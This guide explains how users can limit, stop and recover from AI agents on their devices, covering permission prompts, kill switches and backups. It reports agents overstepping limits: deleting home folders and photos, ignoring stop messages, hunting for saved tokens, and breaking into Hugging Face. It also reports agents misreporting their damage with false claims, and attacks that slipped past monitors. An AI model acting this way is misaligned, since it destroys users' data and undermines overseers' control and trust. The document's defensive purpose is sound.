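### Choosing what a screen agent can reach

The simplest protection is to keep the agent away from logins that the task doesn't need. An agent that compares train times can use a browser with no saved logins. If an agent has to handle email, the user can give it its own mail account and forward the relevant messages. With that setup, the misplaced click in Anna's case would have deleted only forwarded copies and left her inbox intact.

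A separate session protects more. On a computer, the agent can work in a second user account, a virtual machine or a Windows session container. On a phone, the user may have to find an old handset and install only the apps the agent needs. It is safer not to sign in there with her main cloud account, because that could copy her photos and passwords onto the old phone, and deletions there could then spread to the new one.

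If the agent has to run on her main phone, she should keep the list of permitted apps short and choose "Ask every time". She should judge each app by the worst thing the agent could do in it. For example, the agent could spend money in a grocery app with a saved card, so she could remove the card and pay for each order herself. These settings also produce fewer prompts than approving every step would, and people tend to stop reading prompts when they see too many.

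Banking, payment and password apps should stay off the list of allowed apps. The user's main email and text messages should also stay off it unless the task requires them. Many services send login codes and password-reset links there, so an agent that can read those messages may be able to get into accounts whose apps it can't open.

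## Permission prompts and rules the user writes

An approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop a command before it deletes the wrong folder in the workspace. A sandbox can't prevent that mistake, because only the user knows that `Holiday copy` should be deleted and `Holiday` should be kept.

A list of permitted programs also can't determine whether an agent should send an email or make a purchase. Sending a message to the user's landlord, for example, is right only if she asked for it.

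### Approval policies in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has an approval policy, separate from its sandbox setting, that determines when the agent must stop and ask the user. Under `on-request`, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask, so any action the sandbox blocks fails. A third policy, `granular`, keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically refuses the other requests.

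| Sandbox setting | With `on-request` | With `never` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read-only` | Reads files, and asks before editing, running commands or using the network | Only reads files |
| `workspace-write` | Works freely in the workspace, and asks before editing elsewhere or using the network | Works in the workspace and can't ask to leave it |
| `danger-full-access` | Has no sandbox boundary to ask about | Full access mode |

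The name `never` sounds reckless, but with `workspace-write` it is stricter than `on-request`, because the user can't approve an exception by mistake.

Under `on-request`, Codex asks mainly when an action would cross the sandbox boundary, but actions inside the boundary can also do harm. If both holiday folders are in the workspace, Codex can delete the wrong one without asking. An older policy, `untrusted`, asked before any command that could change something, but OpenAI retired it on 20 August 2026, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) recommends `read-only` with `on-request` as the most cautious replacement. With that setup Codex asks before every edit, so a user who is worried about one folder may prefer to keep it outside the workspace, where Codex has to ask before changing it.

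The user should be careful with requests to rerun a failed command without the sandbox. If she agrees because a test script couldn't reach one file, the whole script, including any cleanup step at the end, runs with her own permissions.

In the ChatGPT desktop app, the "Ask for approval" mode combines `workspace-write` with `on-request`. According to OpenAI's *permission modes*, full access appears in the menu only after the user enables it in the settings. A user can also have a second model answer approval prompts for her.

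### What the 93 per cent figure shows

Users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to a widely repeated figure. Parkinson and colleagues, for example, cite it as one vendor's report. It comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample size, period or method for it. The figure probably dates from around March 2026, when Anthropic launched the feature the article describes. By August the rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

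A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code at the time asked by default before every file change and shell command. Most of those requests were probably harmless. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 requests are harmful and that two users each approve 93 per cent of the total. A careful user could reach that rate by refusing all 60 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones she didn't understand, while a careless user could reach it by refusing 70 at random and approving about 56 of the harmful ones.

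In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic measured how often people approve harmful requests. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

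This is much better evidence of careless approval, though it may exaggerate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Those who had answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness. And Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with automatic checks.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. Nearly every request is harmless, so a user who stops reading them saves a lot of time and usually suffers no consequences. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), participants took a median of 33 seconds to judge a prompt that included the relevant history. At that rate, 200 prompts would take about an hour and 50 minutes.

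The other response to fatigue is to turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Since Claude Code's sandbox is optional, many of these sessions may be running with full access. Other users get almost the same result through standing rules. Five per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow every command starting with `python` or a similar interpreter, which can run a program that deletes a home folder just as `rm` can.

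Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They found that the user's review of requests contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, often because the user had chosen a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt lacked the details the user needed to make an informed decision. One user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Because the reports are public complaints, they don't measure how often such losses happen.

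A sandbox that is too strict makes fatigue worse. Each time it blocks a legitimate command, the harness may offer to run the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers lead users to disable the sandbox entirely. Letting the agent write to one more unimportant folder may therefore be safer than making the user approve every exception.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that users may repeatedly approve requests out of fatigue, so a harness shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference for allowing them.

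### Can people write the rules in advance?

Rules the user writes before the agent starts could replace many of these prompts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026).

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. The assistant tried to call the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, announce the trip publicly, and read bank transactions and private messages.

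Yan compared three ways of deciding:

- 34 people allowed or refused every action themselves.
- 44 people decided on ten actions that a model had selected, including all seven cases of overreach. The other eight ran automatically.
- 35 people first wrote four rules. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

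| | Decided on every action | Decided on a model's selection | Wrote rules first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-selected group, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules didn't reliably save time. All three groups allowed most of the required work.

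The participants' rules explain much of this. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about, or 67 per cent, while the people who decided on every action approved 40 per cent. "Do it automatically" rules allowed only 15 more overreach actions, and "never" rules blocked 31.

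Participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the approval rate leaves out the people most likely to refuse. This explains part of the difference between 67 and 40 per cent, but it can't explain all of it. Across the entire rules group, the assistant read private messages for 19 of 35 people, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that decided on everything, and the study wasn't designed to show why.

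The study has other limits. The day was simulated, so participants weren't risking their own money or data. Approving overreach also wasn't always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action allowed the call to the airport, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the gap between that group and the one that decided on every action was slightly larger (25.0 points) among those recruited earlier.

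The results suggest that broad rules covering everything an assistant does would work poorly. "Spend money" includes both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so always allowing it or always forbidding it is wrong for one of them. Participants also didn't always stick to their earlier answers. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to a similar example before the task was later prompted about that kind of overreach, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

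A rule for one task should be easier to write, because the user knows the task and can name the folder. Yan suggests more specific rules, based for example on the recipient or the amount, but hasn't tested them. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners are more comfortable with limited, low-risk access and stricter about sensitive data and destructive actions. "Never" rules, such as "never delete anything in `Pictures`", are best used for that data and those actions. How well an "ask" rule works depends on the quality of the prompt it produces.

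### Two prompts for the same deletion

Suppose Anna has asked an agent to test a cleanup script in `/tmp`. As in Sebastien Guillemot's case, the variable `target` holds the location of her home folder when the agent tries to clear away its test files. A poor prompt shows only the command:

```
Run this command?
rm -rf "$target"

[Yes]  [Yes, and don't ask again for rm]  [No]
```

Anna can't tell what `target` refers to, and the agent is supposed to be deleting test files, so she will probably click "Yes". A useful prompt, with invented numbers, would look like this:

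```
Permanently delete your home folder?

A permission prompt for deleting a folder can show the user's original task alongside what would be lost. For example, if a user asks an agent to "Test the cleanup script in /tmp" and the agent tries to delete /Users/anna, the prompt can show that task, the folder's path, and its contents of 200,000 files totaling 700 GB. It can also warn that the files can't be restored from the Trash and that 3,100 of them are newer than the last backup.

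[Keep the folder]  [Delete 200,000 files]
```

Anna can see the mistake in the resolved folder name. The number of files is a second warning, because a test might leave behind a dozen files. She can judge how bad a wrong answer would be from the line about restoring the files.

The harness has to get these facts from the computer, because a description generated by the model would repeat its mistake of treating `target` as a temporary folder. Just before the deletion, the harness can replace the variable with its value, follow any links or junctions to the real folder, count the files and compare their dates with the date of the last backup. If anything changes after Anna answers, the harness should prompt her again.

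Real prompts often fall well short of this. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a dense shell script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. The script's actual effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in one file.

A harness can't always tell what a command will do before running it, since `python3 cleanup.py` could do almost anything. YoloFS, an experimental file system by Zhong and colleagues, holds a command's changes aside while it runs. The user then sees which files the command added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. In 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer interactions with the user than the ordinary setup and had the same success rate. It can't undo a command's having read a password, so it prompts the user before a command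 reads sensitive files.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much improving permission prompts helps people reject harmful requests. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about requests involving email, cloud documents and purchasing, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55.0 per cent of these harmful requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action. Showing the exact details lowered this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5 per cent. The rate fell to 24.2 per cent when the same facts were reorganised around a plain statement of the consequence.

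That last improvement could be due to chance, so the evidence for giving people more facts is stronger than the evidence for stating the consequence. The experiment didn't include deletions on a personal computer, so it is a guess that a file count would help as much. Even with the best prompt, participants approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

A permission prompt is useful when the right answer depends on what the user wants and she can work it out from the prompt. The harness should allow actions she would always approve, and the sandbox should block those she would always refuse.

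For an agent that tidies a folder of documents, the division might look like this:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read files in the workspace or create new ones there | Allow | The task needs it constantly, and it destroys nothing |
| Edit files that have a recent copy out of the agent's reach | Allow | The user can undo a mistake |
| Permanently delete the user's existing files | Ask once, with the full list | Only she knows which files she wants to keep |
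| Send a message or spend money | Ask | It may be impossible to undo |
| Read another folder of ordinary documents | Ask, and end the access with the session | The task may really need it |
| Read saved passwords, change backups or edit the agent's own settings | Block | Tidying documents never requires it |
| Delete anything outside the workspace | Block | The user has already excluded it |

Asking once about 300 duplicate files is better than asking 300 times, provided the user can open the list and remove files from it. There is some evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. But some of the plan rejections may be about how to do the work rather than safety.

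The user should rely on the operating system to block actions. Codex has rules that allow, forbid or ask about commands that begin with particular words, but OpenAI explains that these rules apply outside the sandbox. A rule against `rm` also won't stop a Python program from deleting the same files.

When a user refuses a request, the agent can try another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for refusing a single action and for ruling out the whole approach. If the prompt has only a "No" button, the user can type the broader refusal as an instruction, but the model may not follow it.

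A permission prompt at 2 a.m. can hold up an agent's overnight job until morning if nobody is there to answer it. For unattended jobs, the user can choose `workspace-write` with `never`, keep the originals outside the workspace, and have the agent list proposed deletions for the user to check the next day.

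## Stopping an agent that is already running

In late February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's safety director, and kept going after she sent it instant messages ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security. She had to run to her Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to stop it.

Krebs on Security doesn't explain why Yue's messages failed, or what she did at the computer to end the deletions. But such a message can fail in several ways. A harness usually passes new messages to the model only when it next calls the model. If the agent has started a script that deletes 9,000 emails, "stop" may not reach the model until the script has finished. Some harnesses hold messages until the whole task is done. Even when the model receives the message, nothing forces it to comply, just as nothing forced it to follow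 Yue's earlier instruction to confirm before acting.

### Asking the model and ending the process

A process is a running program. When a user forces a process to end, the kernel stops running it and removes it from memory, whatever the model outputs. The model may still be writing a reply on a company's server, but the harness is no longer running on the device to carry out the actions in that reply.

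Many harnesses also have a stop button or a stop key, such as Escape. The harness handles this itself without going through the model, so it's more reliable than a typed message and worth trying first. But it depends on the harness working properly, and in some harnesses it doesn't end a script that the agent has already started.

Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This uncertainty is one reason to keep the kill switch where the agent can't change it.

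### The stopping procedure

1. End the harness and every program it started. On Windows, the command `taskkill /PID 4120 /T /F` does both, where 4120 stands for the harness's process number in Task Manager. On a Mac, Activity Monitor can list processes as a hierarchy, so the user can see which ones belong to the harness and force each of them to quit. If she can't find them quickly, she can hold down the power button until the computer turns off, or unplug it if it's a desktop.
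2. Prevent a restart. Remove the agent from the programs that start at login, which are under Login Items in a Mac's System Settings and under Startup apps in Windows Task Manager. Then look for scheduled jobs. Windows keeps them in Task Scheduler, and on a Mac or Linux machine `crontab -l` prints many of them.
3. Cut the network. Turn off Wi-Fi and unplug any network cable.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials, using another device. In each account the agent could use, remove it from the list of connected apps, delete any keys it had and sign out all open sessions.

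This order suits an agent that is destroying files on the device. If the damage is happening in an online account, the user should start with the last step, because she can do it from anywhere. Yue might have been able to disconnect OpenClaw from her mail account through her phone's browser before she reached the Mac mini, if the agent had its own login that she could revoke.

### What each step misses

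A program can keep running after the program that started it has ended. If Anna force-quits only the harness, a cleanup script that it started may keep deleting files, and she gets no more messages about it. Closing a laptop's lid usually only pauses programs, and they continue when the laptop wakes. Turning off the power ends everything running on the device, but she also loses unsaved work in her other programs.

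Some background programs have a setting that makes the operating system restart them as soon as they end. If the agent reappears within seconds, she should turn off its login item first and then end the process. A scheduled job is easier to overlook because nothing is running when she checks. If she once asked an agent to tidy her downloads every night, it may have written a small script and a timer, and both will work without the harness.

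The first two steps don't affect work on other computers. If the agent runs on its maker's servers, it may keep running after Anna quits the app on her laptop, so she has to cancel the task on the maker's website. An agent that can change her mail settings may also have created a filter that deletes new messages as they arrive. The mail provider runs that filter, so it keeps working when her laptop is off.

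Disconnecting the device from the network stops a harness from reaching a remote model, so the agent can't propose anything new. It doesn't stop a script that is already deleting local files, or an agent whose model runs on the device. If the damaged folder synchronises with a cloud service, disconnecting early is still worthwhile because it may keep the deletions from reaching the other copies. The synchronising program may send the deletions once the device is back online, so Anna should pause it before reconnecting.

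An agent can keep using any credential its user forgets to revoke. GPT-5.6 Sol once searched hidden folders for saved access tokens, so if the agent could read the whole home folder, the user should replace every key stored there as well as the one they gave it. Changing a password doesn't always cancel tokens that a service has already issued. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, recommends credentials that expire after a set time. Expiry limits the damage from a forgotten key but doesn't undo a payment or deletion that the service has already accepted.

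Any sudden stop can also leave changes half finished. If Anna stops an agent that is moving 40,000 photos, some will be in the old folder, some in the new one, and one may be incomplete. She'll have to repair this afterwards, but that is rarely a reason to let a destructive agent continue.

### A rehearsal on harmless files

A user can find out how well her own setup stops without risking anything. On a Mac or Linux machine, she creates an empty folder called `stop-test` in her home folder and saves this line in it as `tick.sh`:

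```
while true; do date >> log.txt; sleep 1; done
```

The script adds the current time to a text file once a second and never finishes. She starts the agent in that folder, explains that this is a test, and asks it to run `sh tick.sh` and wait for the result. In a second window, `tail -f ~/stop-test/log.txt` shows each new line as it arrives. Then she tries to stop it:

1. She types "stop" in the chat and watches whether new lines keep coming.
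2. If they do, she presses the harness's stop button.
3. She starts the script again, notes the time, and force-quits the harness as she would in an emergency. If the log still grows, the script has outlived the harness, and `pkill -f tick.sh` will end it.
4. She restarts the computer, logs in, and checks whether the agent has started again by itself.

Some harnesses end any command that runs for more than a few minutes, so a script that stops on its own has probably reached that limit. If she leaves the agent running at home and messages it from her phone, she should also do the rehearsal from the phone. She may need a remote-desktop app, which is much easier to set up before an emergency.

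The last line in the log shows when the script stopped, and her stopping time is the difference between that and the time she noted.

### How many files an agent deletes in the meantime

Suppose she takes 25 seconds to stop the agent. The cleanup script that followed junctions into Craig's live project in September 2026 deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 539 a second. The figures in the table are based on an assumed steady rate of deletion.

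| When the script stops | Files deleted | Share of the 55,550 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 10 seconds | about 5,400 | 10% |
| After 25 seconds | about 13,500 | 24% |
| After 60 seconds | about 32,400 | 58% |
| At an automatic limit of 100 deletions | 100 | 0.2% |

Someone who is watching the screen and knows what to do would probably need about ten seconds to stop the script. Holding down the power button can take nearly that long by itself. Someone away from the screen would not have seen the script run. The automatic limit would have halted it in less than a fifth of a second.

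### Automatic limits

An automatic limit stops the agent when a count reaches a set number, and the simplest one counts steps. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) uses a deliberately faulty test agent that repeats the same harmless call five times a second and never stops on its own. A limit of 50 steps stops it after about ten seconds. This limit would not have helped against the September script, because running a script counts as one step no matter how many files it deletes.

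Something below the harness therefore has to count the deleted files. The file system can block the 101st deletion. A separate program that watches a folder is easier to install, but it detects deletions only after they happen. If it checked once a second, up to about 640 files could be gone before it acted. Neither can count deleted emails, because those deletions happen on the mail provider's server.

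Hemingway's test agent also checks a stop flag before each step. The flag is a value that someone else can change to halt the agent, stored outside the agent so that a misbehaving agent can't switch itself back on. The principle is sound, but Hemingway stores the flag in an environment variable. A running program has its own copy of its environment variables, so changing the flag in another window wouldn't stop the agent. The agent also continues if the flag is missing. A file that the agent can read but not change would work better, with the agent halting if the file is missing. Even then, the agent checks the flag only between steps, so a script that is already running will finish.

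Limits on time and spending help with slower failures. Hemingway retells a widely shared account of two agents that messaged each other in a loop for eleven days while every automatic check showed a healthy system. The owners found out from a $47,000 bill. If the agents spent at a steady rate, about $4,300 a day, a daily limit of $100 would have stopped them after about 34 minutes.

A low limit causes false alarms, because programmers' tools routinely delete thousands of files when they rebuild a project. Suppose a limit of 100 deletions halts one session in ten, and the user needs two minutes to check each time. Over 2,500 sessions a year, she would spend a little over eight hours on alarms. If losing a home folder again means 40 hours of lost work, and the limit would prevent the loss entirely, it saves more time than it takes as long as such losses would otherwise happen more than once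 in 12,000 sessions. The real rate is unknown. She may also start dismissing alarms without reading them, as people do with approval prompts.

The September job would have set off a false alarm even if the script had been correct, because the old mirror held 7,332 files that the agent was supposed to delete. A limit that fits the job does better than a fixed one. If Craig had counted the mirror's files and set the limit at 7,500, the script would have stopped after about 14 seconds. He would have lost between 168 live files, if the mirror's files were deleted first, and 7,500, if the live files were deleted first, so at least 40,718 of the 48,218 live files would have survived.

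Leaving out files that the agent created during the session can also reduce false alarms. The counting program must then check each file's actual location and when it first appeared, or a mistaken `$HOME` could again be treated as a temporary folder.

OpenAI set up an automatic monitor after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios, the monitor alerts staff when an agent inside the company appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so half an hour seems reasonable for an incident that builds up slowly. But at the September script's speed, an agent could delete about 970,000 files in that time, so an agent that is deleting files has to be stopped before anyone investigates.

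### Kill switches for companies

On 3 November 2026, the US security company CrowdStrike introduced AI Kill Switch, part of Falcon Guardian, its software for monitoring agents inside organisations (CrowdStrike, 2026). CrowdStrike describes much the same steps as the manual procedure: an authorised administrator stops the agent where it runs, blocks it from starting again on that computer or group of computers, and cuts off its access to the organisation's network. The software logs each action.

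The first version could not do everything promised in the announcement. At launch, the product could stop agents only at the gateway, the central point through which a company routes traffic between its agents and their models. Stopping them on the endpoint, meaning a device such as a laptop, was to come "soon". CrowdStrike's own blog describes the product more modestly, as quick control over access to models and a foundation for containing agents later.

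Blocking an agent at the gateway keeps it from getting new instructions from its model, much as turning off Wi-Fi does, but a script already running on the laptop would presumably continue. CrowdStrike points out that tools that only watch the network can't see an agent whose model runs on the device. Until the endpoint version arrives, blocking at the gateway can't stop such an agent either.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raises a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He compares a kill switch to a brake, because the driver still has to know when to press it. He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did.

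A test by Anthropic offers some evidence for this. Axios reports that the company ran 40 simulated attacks against its own monitoring, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only 8 all ten times. Those attacks were designed for the test, so the results are weak evidence about accidents. A program can detect a mass deletion by counting deletions, and someone with one agent on one laptop usually knows which agent to stop. But Parnes's point about time applies to that person as much as to a company, because the September script took less than two minutes.

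Rival products differ mainly in what triggers them and what they block. Trust3 AI's version can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. Salesforce's MuleSoft has one that blocks the credentials an agent needs for a single request, a session or a whole company account. All of these products are for organisations with staff to run them. A person with one laptop can get most of the same protection from the four manual steps and a limit on deletions, without waiting for an administrator.

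### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could also order developers to use that ability after a serious incident.

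The bill hadn't become law by early December. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which AI proposals could end up in a final law.

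The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would do very little for someone whose agent is deleting her files. The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The big developers of agents could qualify, but they and the government would control the switch. The bill gives users no control of their own and no right to ask for a shutdown.

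Most of the incidents in the bill are far larger than the loss of a home folder. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. That definition has no minimum amount of damage, so a lawyer might argue that it covers an agent that deletes someone's backups to free up space. Even so, the company would have 15 days to report the incident, and an order to act would come only after the government decided that an incident had occurred.

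The most useful part for a device owner is a duty to be able to suspend a single account, which a developer could use to stop one person's agent remotely. But suspending the account only cuts off the model. The September script no longer needed the model once it had started, so it would have deleted all 55,550 files even with the account suspended. A shutdown order could also cause a small loss of its own if it cut off thousands of agents halfway through moving people's files.

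## Restoring a device after an agent has damaged it

After a user stops a destructive agent, a hasty repair can destroy copies that the agent left intact. But some of those copies expire within a day, so she can't delay the repair for long.

### The order of work

1. Avoid writing to the disk. Pause cloud synchronisation, unplug any backup disk, and look up instructions on another device. Don't install recovery software or download large files on the damaged one.
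2. Find out what changed. Keep the agent's session log, and compare the damaged folders with the newest backup by file name, size and date.
3. Choose a clean copy, which is normally the newest one from before the damage began.
4. Restore into a new, empty folder, then move across only the files that are missing or damaged. If some files have no copy anywhere, restore to an external disk instead, so that nothing overwrites what remains of them.
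5. Check the result. Count the files, open a few from each folder, and run the tests if the folder holds a program. Keep the damaged version until this is done.
6. Replace exposed credentials. The user should already have revoked the old ones while stopping the agent, but restored settings files still contain them, so some programs will fail until she enters new ones.

Deleting a file usually removes its name and marks its disk space as free, but the contents remain until something else is written there. Pawsey's *Removing Files and Directories*, a beginners' lesson, warns that recovery tools may fail because that space can be reused. In a demonstration, the Linux company Red Hat recovered a small file deleted with `rm`, but this depends on knowing where the file was on the disk or searching the disk with special tools. Recovery is less likely on the solid-state drives in most current laptops,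 which usually clear freed space in the background.

On a Mac, unplugging the backup disk is the safer way to stop Time Machine, the built-in backup program, from copying the damage. Switching off automatic backups would be a mistake because Apple's *About Time Machine local snapshots* gives that as the way to delete the snapshots stored on the Mac, and one of them may be the newest good copy. The Mac also deletes snapshots when it needs space, which is another reason not to download anything large.

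The agent's account of the damage isn't reliable. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of damage by agents. In 68 per cent of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11 per cent it made false claims, including invented recovery steps in one case. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten noticed only later, when the newest backup may contain the damage too.

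Restoring files into a separate folder protects newer work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the later edit in all eight tests. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change, kept the later edit in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits had changed the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

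### Fifteen years of family photos

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on a user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. He had allowed it to delete temporary Office files, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Cowork deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photos she had taken over 15 years.

In a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Claude explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on the existing photos folder, which it had mistaken for a separate, empty one. Davidov wrote that the agent had been trying to rename something. The agent may have created `Photos` and then tried to remove `photos`, which Macs treat as the same folder by default. This guess fits both accounts, but neither article goes into that much detail.

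The agent had deleted the photos with a command, so they weren't in the Trash. They were also gone from iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage. NDTV reports that Time Machine and ordinary disk recovery failed, but doesn't explain why. Davidov then called Apple, whose support staff told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. When he posted about it, he was watching "tens of thousands of files" load.

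Davidov said Apple's support helped recover the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. He is the only source for the case, and nobody has published a count of the photos before and after.

The recovery worked partly because he acted within 30 days and nobody had emptied the online bin. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* warns that users can't recover files they have permanently removed, and an agent using a browser signed in to iCloud could do this. To recover files from iCloud Drive, the user opens it on iCloud.com, clicks Recently Deleted in the sidebar, and then clicks Recover All. Files from other apps are under Data Recovery, in the toolbar menu. The user can do this on another computer to avoid writing to the damaged disk.

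### Where to look for a good copy

| Type of copy | What it can restore | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trash or Recycle Bin | Files that a person or program moved there | Command-line deletion skips it, and it doesn't hold the old contents of overwritten files |
| Version history | Earlier versions of the files it covers | It may leave out recent or large files, and an agent can delete a history stored on the device |
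| Local snapshots | The disk as it was at a recent moment | They are on the same disk as the originals and soon expire |
| Cloud synchronisation | Deleted files and old versions, often for 30 days | It copies deletions and damage to every device, and emptying the online bin is final |
| Off-device backup | Everything in it, with older versions if the program keeps them | It misses the newest work, and an agent can damage it while it's connected |
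| Agent's checkpoints | Files that the agent changed with its own editing tools | They may leave out changes made by commands |

The trash is the quickest place to look, but it often doesn't help after an agent's mistake. The Windows command `del` skips it, as `rm` does, and Microsoft's reference page *del* warns that users can't retrieve a file deleted with the command. Overwriting a file doesn't put the old version in the trash either, and overwriting was slightly more common than deletion in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, at 44 per cent against 39.

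Git can restore overwritten files, but only to versions the user has committed. It also doesn't track files the user has told it to ignore, which often include large files and files with credentials. Git stores its local history in an ordinary folder, which can also be damaged. The September script emptied parts of Craig's.

Time Machine saves a local snapshot about once an hour and keeps it for 24 hours, according to Apple. These snapshots help only if the user notices the damage within a day and the disk still works. Backups on a separate disk go back further. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *Time Machine in Sonoma* (2023), Time Machine keeps hourly backups for the past 24 hours, daily ones for the past month, and weekly ones before that, but deletes backups sooner if the disk runs short of space.

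OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, lets Microsoft 365 subscribers restore all their files there to how they were at an earlier time within the past 30 days. The user picks the earliest action she wants to undo from a list of recent activity, which also helps her see what changed. OneDrive then undoes that action and every later one, including her own edits. Microsoft's *Restore your OneDrive* explains that files created since that time go to the online recycle bin, where she can still retrieve them.

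OneDrive's version history lets users restore single files, but according to Microsoft's *Restore your OneDrive files*, they have to repeat the steps for each one. At 30 seconds a file, restoring 1,200 files would take ten hours.

An agent's checkpoints are convenient but wouldn't have helped in the worst cases. Claude Code creates one before each prompt from the user, and typing `/rewind` opens a menu for returning to it. Anthropic warns that checkpoints record only edits made with Claude's file-editing tools, so they miss anything a shell command deletes, moves or overwrites. They would have missed both the script that destroyed Craig's project and the command that deleted Sebastien Guillemot's home folder. Rewinding also usually doesn't undo edits made by subagents, the extra agents Claude starts for part of a job. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints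 and by default deletes them after about 30 days.

The undo log in OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), also missed the side effects of commands. To fill this gap, OpenDev's developers added a hidden Git repository, separate from the user's own, that records the project at each step. This repository is in the user's home folder, so a mistaken `rm -rf "$HOME"` would delete it along with everything else there unless a sandbox prevented that.

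### Keeping a backup out of the agent's reach

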